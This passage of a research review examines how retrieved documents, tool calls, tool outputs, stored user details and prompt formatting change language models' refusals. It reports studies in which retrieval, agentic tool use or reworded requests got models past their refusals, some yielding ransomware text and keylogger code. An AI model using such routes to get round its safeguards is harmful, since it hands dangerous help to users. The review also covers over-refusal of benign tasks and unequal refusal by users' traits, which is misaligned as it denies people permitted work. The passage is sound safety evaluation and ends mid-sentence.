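The two studies differ on harmless on-topic text. An and colleagues saw a large rise in unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B even with safe passages, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw no rise for its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. The most likely reason is that An and colleagues sorted documents by whether they were safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted them by whether they answered the question. Some of An and colleagues' safe passages may therefore have contained answers. All of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's documents were ordinary Wikipedia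 articles, even those that contained the harmful answer, and a safety classifier might well have rated some of those safe too.

The type of question may also have contributed. Many questions in RAG-Safety-Bench concern details from a single article, which a small model is unlikely to have memorised. If harmless passages work by helping a model recall what it already knows, they should have less effect on such questions. The change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 is a third possible reason. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

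Neither study shows how current leading models behave. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. They also ran each question only once per condition, at temperature 0, so changes of a few points may be noise.

### Is the content of the documents irrelevant?

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". The study compared plain models with agents that were built on the same models and could search Wikipedia or the web. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused on two benchmarks, XSTest and SafeArena. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards.

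| Model | XSTest: alone | XSTest: Wikipedia | XSTest: Wikipedia, safety prompt | SafeArena: alone | SafeArena: Wikipedia | SafeArena: Wikipedia, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96 | 68 | 84 | 90 | 62 | 68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98 | 86 | 97 | 82 | 65 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 63 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 81 | 87 | 86 | 57 | 70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 85 | 76 | 75 | 68 | 70 |

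Refusals fell in all ten comparisons, though the fall for GPT-4o mini on SafeArena is within the margin of error. Models sometimes still answered safely when they stopped refusing. With access to Wikipedia, Llama's and Mistral's refusal rates on XSTest fell by similar amounts (12 and 14 points), but Llama's average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5, while Mistral's fell from 4.81 to 4.29.

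To find the cause, Yu and colleagues varied how much the Llama agent retrieved and how accurately. Retrieving a single document produced most of the fall in safety. Letting the agent search four times, with ten documents each time, lowered safety only a little more. A better search method, which raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7%, did not reduce safety further and often improved it slightly.

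These results suggest that the amount and accuracy of retrieval matter little. But every version of the agent searched for documents related to the request, so the results don't rule out an effect of the documents' content. No version received random documents or ran in the same agent program with empty search results. The accuracy figures also come from a separate set of factual claims, so they don't measure how relevant the documents were to the harmful requests.

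The random-document results contradict the strong form of the claim. Under the same instruction, Ministral gave the harmful content in 90.7% of cases when a document contained it and in 0.9% when the documents were random, so the content of the documents strongly affects what the model reveals.

A weaker form of the claim remains plausible. Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieval leads a model to summarise information instead of judging the request, or that an instruction to retrieve and answer overrides its safety instructions. In either case, a model given useless documents would report that it had found nothing, without objecting to the question. Many models did this when given random documents. But these replies could also come from a model that simply follows its template, so they don't prove that retrieval changed how the model assesses harm.

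There is some evidence that instructions play a part. The safety prompt raised refusals in nine of the ten comparisons in the table, by as much as 16 points, and brought Llama within a point of its original rate on XSTest. But the prompt also let the agent change its search, and so perhaps its documents, which means these comparisons don't isolate the effect of wording. A better experiment would combine each type of document with each instruction, including random documents with permission to answer from general knowledge.

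Notes on how to do things may also make a model more likely to act. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined agents that retrieve records of their own past tasks. It manually reviewed cases in which harmless records turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and attributed the change to the records' focus on action. For example, a record about lighting something may be harmless in one household task and dangerous in another. The review covered only responses that became unsafe, so it can't show how often such records make an agent safer.

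Larger models lost fewer refusals. On XSTest, access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate of the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 from 99% to 68%, but that of the 27-billion-parameter version only from 100% to 94%. On SafeArena, the largest version's refusal rate still fell by 21 points. Yu and colleagues also tested 250 harmless prompts, but they scored the replies for harmful content, not for refusal, so it is unclear whether the agents became worse at recognising harm or more willing to answer any prompt.

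### Harmless questions beside harmful text

Retrieved text can also cause over-refusal. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, a benchmark that measures how often harmful passages have this effect. One item pairs a harmless question about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain with two ordinary medical passages, followed by one offering a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

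The benchmark has 2,970 items in six domains, including medicine, chemistry and law. Each item has three, five or seven passages in one of fifteen arrangements of harmful and harmless text. On the 263 harmless questions in the test set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Maskey and colleagues report that harmless passages alone had little effect on the Llama model, but placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled its refusals. With the arrangement fixed, going from three passages to seven increased refusals by roughly 20 to 25%. The model refused most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

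Some of the refusals in these figures may be due to a lack of information. The template's instructions were to use only the passages, and replacing a harmless passage with a harmful one also removes material that could answer the question. If every passage is harmful, a model might correctly reply that none of them helps. The judge had no separate label for such a reply, only direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. Replacing the same passages with irrelevant harmless ones would show how many refusals were due to the missing material and how many to the harmful text.

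Maskey and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal by changing the model's internal activity as it writes. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They averaged the hidden states for harmless questions that the model had answered with harmless passages, and did the same for harmless questions that it had refused with harmful passages present. The difference between the averages gives a steering vector:

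v = mean(answered, harmless passages) − mean(refused, harmful passages present).

As the model generates each token t, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state at the chosen layer:

h̃ₜ = hₜ + αv,

where α sets the strength. The model needs no retraining. Over-refusal fell from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama, or from about 140 questions to 11, and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Maskey and colleagues chose the layer and strength using part of the test set.

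More seriously, they describe the method as preserving legitimate refusals but report no refusal rate on harmful questions after steering. The two groups used to compute the vector differ both in whether the model refused and in whether harmful text was present. Adding the vector could therefore make the model less sensitive to harmful text in general, including in the question.

The steering might also have moved only the refusal threshold, without changing how well the model distinguishes harmful questions from harmless ones. Lowering Llama's over-refusal from 53.4% to 4.3% reduces z(F), the z-score of the over-refusal rate, by 1.80. In that case, if the model originally refused 95% of harmful questions, the same shift would reduce that rate to about 44%.

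## Tool calls, tool outputs and stored user details

In most retrieval experiments, the model received the documents before it wrote anything. An agent, by contrast, decides when to call a tool, and each output enters its context partway through the task. Some agents also store details about the user, such as a job or an illness, and carry them into later tasks.

### The same requests with and without tools

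*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) compares how eleven multimodal models (MLLMs), which read images as well as text, respond to the same harmful requests with and without tools. Each request pairs an image with a question, such as a picture of a pickpocket at work with "How can I do this?" The 7,937 requests came from three benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and HoliSafe. With tools, a model could list the objects in the image, read any text in it, zoom in, or run code on it, repeatedly if it chose, up to a limit.

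The refusal failure rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. GPT-5.2 judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled responses. Its instructions also count an answer as safe if it recognises the risk and gives a suitable warning, so presumably only unsafe answers count as failures. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks, with 95% confidence intervals for the change.

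| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | +2.3 ± 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | +4.7 ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | +12.6 ± 1.6 |
| Mean of all eleven | 32.3% | 38.0% | +5.7 |

GPT-5.4 had the smallest rise and GLM-5V-Turbo the largest. Failures rose in every model on every benchmark.

Many responses also changed in the opposite direction to these averages. Across all models, the published counts add up to 9,258 refusals that became failures when tools were available and 5,087 failures that became refusals. Run-to-run noise would cause changes in both directions about equally, so it can't explain the surplus of lost refusals, but it could explain many of the individual changes. Takehi and colleagues observed that repeated responses from commercial models were qualitatively stable, but they don't report how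 often outcomes changed between repeated runs without tools, so the share due to noise is unknown. The counts also don't fully match the failure rates. For Kimi K2.6 on VLSBench, the increase in failures is 6.9 points when calculated from the counts and 16.8 points when calculated from the rates.

The experiment included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether tools shifted the models' refusal threshold or made them worse at recognising harm.

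A list of the objects in a picture is relevant to a question about that picture, and may even make the harm more obvious, so the tool outputs are not distractors in the strict sense either. The study therefore measures the effect of using tools, and it applies to irrelevant content only if the rise does not depend on what the tools return.

### A zoom tool that does nothing

Takehi and colleagues gave models only the zoom tool, in either a working version or a fake one that returned the original image unchanged. The failure rate was 34.0% with the working tool and 34.2% with the fake one. They conclude that calling a tool matters more than the content it returns.

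The result rules out the explanation that zooming in hides the harmful part of the picture. But both versions return an image related to the request, so the test doesn't show what happens when a tool returns something irrelevant or nothing. It also leaves out the tools that return text.

Those tools may account for some of the rise in failures. If the zoom test covered the same models and requests as the main experiment, zooming alone raised failures by only about 2 points over the 32.3% without tools, a third of the rise with all four tools. The rest might come from the content of the text outputs, or from models making more calls when they have more tools.

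### More calls, more failures

The paper's first of two proposed explanations is context dilution. As tool outputs accumulate, the harmful request becomes a smaller and less prominent part of what the model reads. To test this, Takehi and colleagues took the requests that each model had refused without tools and grouped them by how many tools the model called when tools were available. Failures were close to zero with no calls and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more.

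Dilution would produce this pattern, but the number of calls depended on the models' own behavior. A model that is going to help will follow its instructions and use the tools to examine the picture, which it rarely needs to do in order to refuse. The decision to comply may therefore cause the calls. Ambiguous requests could also lead a model both to look more closely and to refuse less reliably.

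The way requests were selected also introduces regression to the mean. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 60% of the time. If it refuses once without tools, the request enters the sample, and the model has a 40% chance of not refusing it on the next run even if tools have no effect. Because the sample contains only initial refusals, any change will look like a loss of safety.

Selecting the opposite cases makes the size of this effect clearer. With tools, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 623 (10%) of the roughly 6,450 requests it had refused without them, but it also refused 285 (19%) of the roughly 1,490 it had not refused without them. An experimenter who looked only at the second group would have concluded that tools make the model safer.

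Regression to the mean weakens the evidence on the number of calls, particularly if the model makes more calls on borderline requests, but it doesn't affect the main comparison, which includes every request. In a stronger test of the number of calls, the experimenter would set that number at random and run the calls by script before the model could answer.

### Repeating the request

The second test of dilution repeats the request. After a model that had used at least one tool gave its final answer, the program discarded that answer, showed the model the original image and question again, and asked for a new answer with the tools switched off. The added message did not mention safety. Takehi and colleagues report that repeating the request lowered the refusal failure rate by 7.6% on average, and that the rate fell for every model on every benchmark.

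The paper doesn't specify whether the 7.6% reduction is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably relative. A relative reduction would lower the 38.0% average to about 35.1%, undoing half of the rise caused by tools. A reduction of 7.6 points would lower it to 30.4%, which is below the rate without tools and doesn't fit the paper's description of the remedy as only partial.

The original request had been in the context throughout, so repeating it changed its prominence and position but added no new information, which is consistent with dilution. But a reminder might make any model more careful, even one that tool outputs had not distracted, and a user who asks the same thing twice may seem to want the model to reconsider. Switching off the tools could also have contributed, since it made the exchange more like ordinary chat.

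Three controls would help separate these possibilities. Repeating the request to models that never had tools would show how much a reminder alone affects refusals. Sending a neutral message, such as a request for the final answer, would isolate the effect of the extra turn and the missing tools. Testing harmless requests would show whether repetition also increases over-refusal.

The fake zoom tool gave the model the full original image again, but the model failed at least as often as with the working tool. This is some evidence against a simple version of dilution. The repetition test repeated both the image and the question, so perhaps the question has to be repeated as well to reduce failures.

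### Prompt structure and opening sentences

The prompts with tools necessarily differed from those without, so Takehi and colleagues checked whether the wording caused the rise. They gave five commercial models either a short prompt or a longer one with a structured procedure, each with and without tools.

| Prompt | Failures without tools | Failures with tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
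| Short | 22.0% | 25.8% | +3.8 |
| Structured | 22.1% | 26.3% | +4.2 |

The structure of the prompt made at most half a point of difference. However, even the short tool prompt included the instruction "Use tools to answer", while the version without tools had instructions to answer questions about images. The test therefore separates the effect of tool use from that of the prompt's length and structure, but not from that of the instruction to use tools. Separating those two would require a condition that offers tools without asking the model to use them.

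The rise also appeared outside the experimenters' own program. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of requests in its ordinary mode and 48.2% in Agentic Vision, Google's built-in mode for using tools on images. Because Google controls that mode, the experimenters could not see which tools it used or keep other conditions the same.

The second proposed explanation is safety focus displacement, in which a model's focus shifts away from safety and toward reporting what its tools found. The evidence comes from how refusals begin. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 52.3% of answers with tools opened by describing the image or the tool results, compared with about 19% without tools. With tools, the share opening with a direct refusal fell from 55.6% to 37.4%, and the share opening with a safety statement fell from 25.8% to 10.3%.

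The comparison includes only refusals, which keeps harmful answers from distorting it but also means that an opening description didn't stop any model in the sample from refusing. Both structured prompts include an instruction to describe the image, and the tool version adds one to analyse what each tool returns, so these instructions partly explain the longer reports of observations. The figures show a change in how models refuse. An experiment could test whether that change is linked to failures by fixing the opening sentence and measuring how often the model goes on to comply.

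### Tools in text-only agents

Two recent studies make similar comparisons without images. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm and moved from chat to tool use in steps. First they added a system prompt describing the model as an agent. Then they made the tools visible but told the model to reply in prose, and finally told it to make the tool call. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

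| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt had little effect, but refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible. This condition is close to the one missing from the image experiment. It suggests that some of the change doesn't require tool outputs, since refusals can fall before a model has read any.

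This conclusion is less certain because the scoring method changed at the same step as the first large fall. A judge model labelled the chat replies, but once tools were visible, a fixed rule checked for calls to the functions that the harmful task required. The judge might have counted a chat model's statement that it was unable to send emails as a refusal. If the rule treats every reply without such a call as a refusal, a model that obeyed the instruction to answer in prose would also appear to refuse. Part of the further fall in the last column could then reflect obedience to a different instruction.

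The visible tools included those needed to do harm and seven generic ones, so they were not irrelevant to the request. Showing only unrelated tools would test whether irrelevant tools change refusals. Gamage used descriptions of unneeded cloud tools, but measured compliance with a formatting rule rather than refusals.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, both in chat and with tools. Under ordinary prompting, the rate at which requests refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls ranged from 9.8% for Command R 7B to 51.9% for Qwen3 14B. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt lowered Gemma 3 27B's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's was still 39%.

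This measure selects requests that the model refused once, so regression to the mean affects it too. Across all requests, though, unsafe calls were more common than chat failures in only two of the five models. Qwen failed to refuse 24.7% of requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 54.4% with tools, while Gemma failed to refuse 36.7% in chat and made unsafe calls on 17.2% with tools.

These rates are not fully comparable either, because a model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help in chat or doing anything useful as an agent. Command R's rate is low because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, so they differed from the chat versions in wording as well as mode.

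Counting tool calls is still necessary because a model can refuse in its text and make the forbidden call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) set out to measure this failure in *Mind the GAP*.

### Noisy tool outputs

None of these studies adds irrelevant material to what a tool returns. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do, but they measure completion of ordinary tasks rather than refusals. They identified five kinds of tool noise in records of real interactions: failed calls, incomplete responses, false information, misleading signals, and large amounts of irrelevant or low-value content. They also added noise to the user's instructions, such as ambiguity or unneeded background.

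GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-Bench, a set of multi-turn tasks with tools, fell from 81% to 61% with tool noise and to 72% with user noise. Claude 4.5 Sonnet with reasoning fell from 73% to 57% with tool noise and to 65% with user noise. These figures don't separate the effect of irrelevant content from that of other kinds of noise. The noise is also harsher than what an agent would ordinarily meet, because Wang and colleagues adjusted the instructions for their noise generator to lower a reference model's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable.

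No published study appears to have tested how adding irrelevant tool outputs affects a text-only agent's refusals of harmful or unauthorised requests. An experimenter could test this with AgentHarm's simulated tools by appending irrelevant text, such as a museum's opening hours, to every search result in both the harmful task and its benign version.

An agent that refuses immediately never receives a tool output, so noise in the output could affect only the runs in which the agent has already made a call. If most refusals are immediate, comparing overall refusal rates would dilute any effect. The experiment could instead start every run just after the same first call, with either the clean or the noisy output in the context, and measure whether the agent still makes a delayed refusal.

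If noise such as a failed search breaks a task, excluding the broken runs from the analysis could remove more harmful tasks than harmless ones. It is therefore better to start with irrelevant text that leaves the useful result intact.

### A sentence about the user's health

Stored details about the user reach the agent before it makes any tool calls. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, presented at ICLR 2026, Yildirim tested eight models on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks and their benign versions. The models received each task alone, after a short user biography, and after the same biography with the sentence "I have a mental health condition" added. The biography describes a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and sometimes travels.

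The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the models refused.

| Model | Harmful: alone | Harmful: biography | Harmful: biography and disclosure | Benign: alone | Benign: biography | Benign: biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 46.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 19.3 | 27.8 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 59.1 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
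| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 61.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2 | 38.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Refusals of harmful tasks rose at each step in these models, though not in all eight. But adding the disclosure to the biography did not significantly change any model's refusals of harmful or benign tasks after Yildirim corrected for testing several models at once. The largest change was the 8-point rise in Opus 4.5's refusals of benign tasks.

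The evidence for an effect is stronger for the ordinary biography. It raised refusals of benign tasks by 10.2 points for Opus 4.5 and 8.5 points for Haiku 4.5, and refusals of harmful tasks by 9.1 points for DeepSeek 3.2. These increases remained significant after the same correction, but they are somewhat less certain than the tests suggest because the tests treat all 176 tasks as independent.

With the biography and disclosure added, Opus 4.5 refused nearly half of the benign tasks. Testing only harmful tasks would miss this, because on those the additions look harmless or slightly beneficial. The model's criterion c, calculated from the rates in the table, moves from −0.50 to −0.80, which is a stronger bias towards refusing. Discrimination, d′, falls from 2.17 to 1.80, though this is uncertain because the model failed to refuse only eight to ten harmful tasks in each condition.

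The benign tasks are too easy to establish that DeepSeek 3.2 improved, even though it refused more harmful tasks and no more benign ones. A shift in its refusal threshold large enough to raise harmful refusals from 47.7% to 61.9% would raise benign refusals only from 0.6% to about 1.6%, or from one task to about three, which is too small a change for the experiment to detect reliably.

Yildirim also tested whether the response was specific to mental health by replacing the mental health sentence, for three of the models, with one about a chronic health condition or a physical disability. None of the three disclosures reliably changed refusals compared with the biography alone. On benign tasks, only the mental health sentence reliably lowered the completion score, by 3.6 points for DeepSeek 3.2 and 5.0 for Sonnet 4.5. But nearly identical comparisons were not significant in the main analysis,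 where the correction for multiple comparisons covered eight models instead of three, so the evidence for an effect specific to mental health is weak.

### When a personal detail is irrelevant

A user's mental health condition has no bearing on whether an agent should order a forged passport or report a lost one. For tasks like these, the disclosure is a distractor, and any consistent change in refusals is an error. The same disclosure would be relevant to a request for a large quantity of medication, where it might justify more caution or a different kind of help. Yildirim doesn't report results by type of task, so readers can't tell whether the changes occurred on tasks where the disclosure was relevant.

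An agent that stores the disclosure and reads it before every task could also treat the user unfairly, because a small increase in over-refusal would apply to every harmless request they make. Refusing more harmful tasks would not make up for this if the user only asks for harmless ones.

Details that seem unrelated to a request may still lead a model to infer things about the user. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, found that the American football team a user supported could change GPT-3.5's refusals about as much as a direct statement of political views. The model appeared to infer the user's politics from the team. Even an accurate inference would not be a good reason to refuse a request that the model would accept from someone else.

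More recent models also show such differences. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Scout declined political questions 13.5% of the time when the user's biography suggested conservative views, 4.4 times its rate for users at the other end of the political spectrum. The questions were not harmful, so this is evidence of unequal over-refusal, but it is little evidence of whether such details weaken refusals of harmful requests.

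The effect of the ordinary biography in Yildirim's experiment is harder to explain this way, because hobbies and an office job give little reason for suspicion. The biography also put extra text before the task, including the line "Here is what I want you to do:". Replacing it with an impersonal passage of the same length would show whether the agents were reacting to the person described or to any extra text before the task.

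## Formatting and layout changes

Unlike adding a user biography, formatting noise changes only the layout of what an agent reads. The main experiments on formatting alone measure accuracy on classification tasks, while most refusal studies also change the wording of the request, which can change what the user is asking for.

### Kinds of formatting noise

An agent reads text in many formats. The developer may write the system prompt with headings and bulleted lists, tools often return JSON (a data format that labels each value), and users make typing errors. The software that runs the model also adds a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, and padding tokens, which bring requests of different lengths to the same length so that the model can process them together.

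| Change | Example | Is the meaning the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Separators | a dash instead of a colon after "Task" | yes |
| Case | "TASK" instead of "Task" | yes for labels, not always for content ("US" and "us") |
| Spacing | two line breaks instead of one | yes in prose, no in code where indentation matters |
| Markup | bold text instead of a heading | nearly, though bold can add emphasis |
| Order of fields | the date before the name | yes, unless one field refers to another |
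| Data format | plain text instead of JSON | nearly |
| Order of tool descriptions | the email tool before the search tool | yes, unless the order implies a preference |
| Typing errors | "resevation" | nearly, but "now" for "not" reverses a sentence |
| Chat template | different markers around the user's turn | yes, if the model can still tell who is speaking |
| Batch padding | filler tokens before the request | yes, because the model should never process them |

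Changing the data format needs particular care with agents, because a request inside a JSON field may look like data to process, while the same request in plain text looks like an instruction to follow. An agent that responds differently to the two formats is not necessarily making a mistake.

Data format had a large effect on at least one older model. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, found a 42% difference in GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on a set of law questions between JSON and Markdown prompts. (Markdown is a simple notation for headings, lists and emphasis.)

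### FormatSpread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents FormatSpread, the best-known method for measuring sensitivity to formatting. It generates equivalent prompt formats for a task and estimates the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst.

A small grammar defines the formats. Each field has a descriptor d such as "Passage", a separator s such as a colon, and a slot for the text. With f for a function that changes case, a field is

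f(d) + s + text,

where + joins pieces of text. A complete format joins several fields with a spacer c, such as a line break:

field₁ + c + field₂ + c + … + fieldₙ.

Other rules cover lists of answer options, which can be labeled with letters, digits or Roman numerals in various kinds of brackets. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors and differ only in these choices. The grammar changes the case of descriptors but never of the text, because changing the text's case could change its meaning.

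If m(pᵢ) is the model's accuracy with format pᵢ, the spread is

maxᵢ m(pᵢ) − minᵢ m(pᵢ).

Testing hundreds of formats on every example would be expensive. FormatSpread therefore treats the search like a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its accuracy, given the examples tested so far.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
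3. Test the format with the highest value on a small batch of new examples, and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then search for the worst format in the same way.

This method concentrates the tests on promising formats but still tries formats with few results. With 320 formats and 51,200 tests, its estimate of the spread was within one point of the true value, compared with four points when every format received the same number of tests.

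The median spread was 7.5 points with only ten random formats per task, across 53 classification tasks, several models and different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The paper's best-known figure is a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a search over 320 formats.

Very small edits sometimes had large effects. In one task, the model sorted passages into four types of stereotype or anti-stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels rather than just making its answers random.

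The effects were also hard to predict. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in succession, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, and changing the format had a 14% chance of reversing the ranking of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B by at least two points.

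The spread in refusal rates needs a noise floor even more than a simple difference does, because it compares the highest and lowest of several results. Suppose an agent refuses each of 100 requests with probability 0.9, whatever the format. Its measured refusal rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, so ten formats tested once each would show an average spread of about 9 points by chance. Adding formats can increase the spread but not reduce it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would increase it by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks.

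FormatSpread also searches for the best and worst formats, while an application's users usually get whichever format its developer chose. The results with randomly drawn formats are therefore more relevant to ordinary noise than the results of the search.

### The dispute over scoring

A scoring program can mark a model's correct answer wrong because of its form. Sclar and colleagues used two scoring methods. Exact prefix matching requires the output to begin with the expected answer, so "The answer is B" fails if the expected answer is "B". Probability ranking checks which of the permitted answers the model assigns the highest probability. Changing a single element of the prompt's format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases with prefix matching, but only 11% with ranking.

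Much of the reported sensitivity to formatting may come from how responses are scored, as Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model compared each response with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent between templates, as the average rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

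(Hua and colleagues also report that Gemma's accuracy varied by 0.17, or 17 points, with the judge. Twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.5 points can't be that far apart, so the correct figure is probably 0.017.)

Rule-based scoring is unstable when the rules are rigid. On mathematics problems, a scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

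Some answers changed between templates even though the averages were stable. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of them, the answer was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12, while on the other 27% at least one template changed the outcome. Even a 2.6% chance of a different outcome with each template would produce that 27% if the templates acted independently. The share of questions with changed outcomes ranged from 12% on the short factual benchmark to 48% on the graduate science benchmark.

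These templates also mixed formatting changes with rewording, because GPT-4o wrote them as paraphrases with different instructions, option labels and ways of asking for the answer. The steady averages therefore reflect both kinds of change together, and they don't show how models respond to the odder separators and spacings in FormatSpread's grammar.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) found that formatting changes alone still had large effects on small models. It used almost the same formats as Sclar and colleagues on 52 tasks, and tested two larger models on ten of those tasks. The table shows the average spread on the ten tasks. The right-hand column shows the spread when the model gets each question in several formats and the majority answer counts.

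| Model | Accuracy | Spread in points | Spread with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some individual tasks for the two larger models.

Some of the small models' spread probably comes from the scoring method too. When the program compared Gemma 2 9B's generated answers with the expected text, the standard deviation across formats averaged 16 points over the 52 tasks, compared with 1.5 with probability ranking. The figures were 7 and 2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 5.5 and 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. So the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the scoring method accounts for much of the variation in small models, and neither found that formatting has no effect.

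Seleznyov and colleagues tested a remedy called Batch Calibration, which measures how much a model favours each answer on average over a batch of questions and subtracts that preference. It significantly reduced the spread in six of eight models, while fine-tuning on varied formats did so in only one. Since Batch Calibration helped, part of the remaining effect is probably a shift in a model's general preference for certain answers, alongside a change in its ability to find the right one. For refusals, the equivalent would be a shift in the refusal threshold.

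The dispute matters here because many experiments detect refusals by checking responses against a list of phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical. Newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons. A phrase list that works on an older model could miss many of a newer model's refusals. A format that changed only the wording of refusals would also appear to change how often the model refused.

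A judge model may also help less with refusals than it did in Hua and colleagues' experiments, where it could compare each response with the correct answer. A refusal judge has to classify partial or evasive responses as refusals or not without such a reference.

### Variants of harmful requests

Refusal studies have mostly tested changes in wording. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that rewording a system prompt can shift the refusal threshold, but the studies covered here reword the user's request.

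*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest set of variants. It contains 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, all phrased as instructions. It also contains 20 variants of each request, or 8,800 in all, including questions, slang, misspellings and translations. In tests of more than 50 models, how often models fulfilled requests differed significantly between variants. Models responded inconsistently to less common languages and dialects and to technical terms, among other variants.

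Few of these variants are formatting noise. Misspellings come closest, while questions and slang are rewordings. Some others use persuasion or encode the request, so an average over all 20 would be a poor measure of how accidental changes affect refusals.

The scoring also makes the languages harder to compare. Xie and colleagues counted a response as fulfilling the request if it contained substantial help, and as a refusal otherwise. This avoids relying on phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a model that misunderstood a request in Tamil and wrote something unrelated would count as having refused. A high refusal rate in a less common language could therefore reflect poor comprehension.

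### Rewording in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o

Heverin (2026) looked more closely at individual requests in a smaller study, *Prompt Injection Evaluations*. The study started with 66 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, all for malicious software or related text. Heverin made 25 versions of each request using five kinds of rewording, such as changing the level of detail, and labelled the responses by hand.

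| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Original requests with at least one non-refusal | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Non-refusals, ransomware text | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Non-refusals, keylogger code | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Non-refusals, malware code | 0% | 0% |

All of GPT-4o's non-refusals came from versions of 18 of the 65 original requests, with about four for each. If every version had had the same 4.4% chance of not being refused, about 67% of the original requests would have had at least one non-refusal, rather than 28%. The type of output requested also mattered more than the kind of rewording.

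Heverin measures the instability of a single request with Refusal Boundary Entropy, which is

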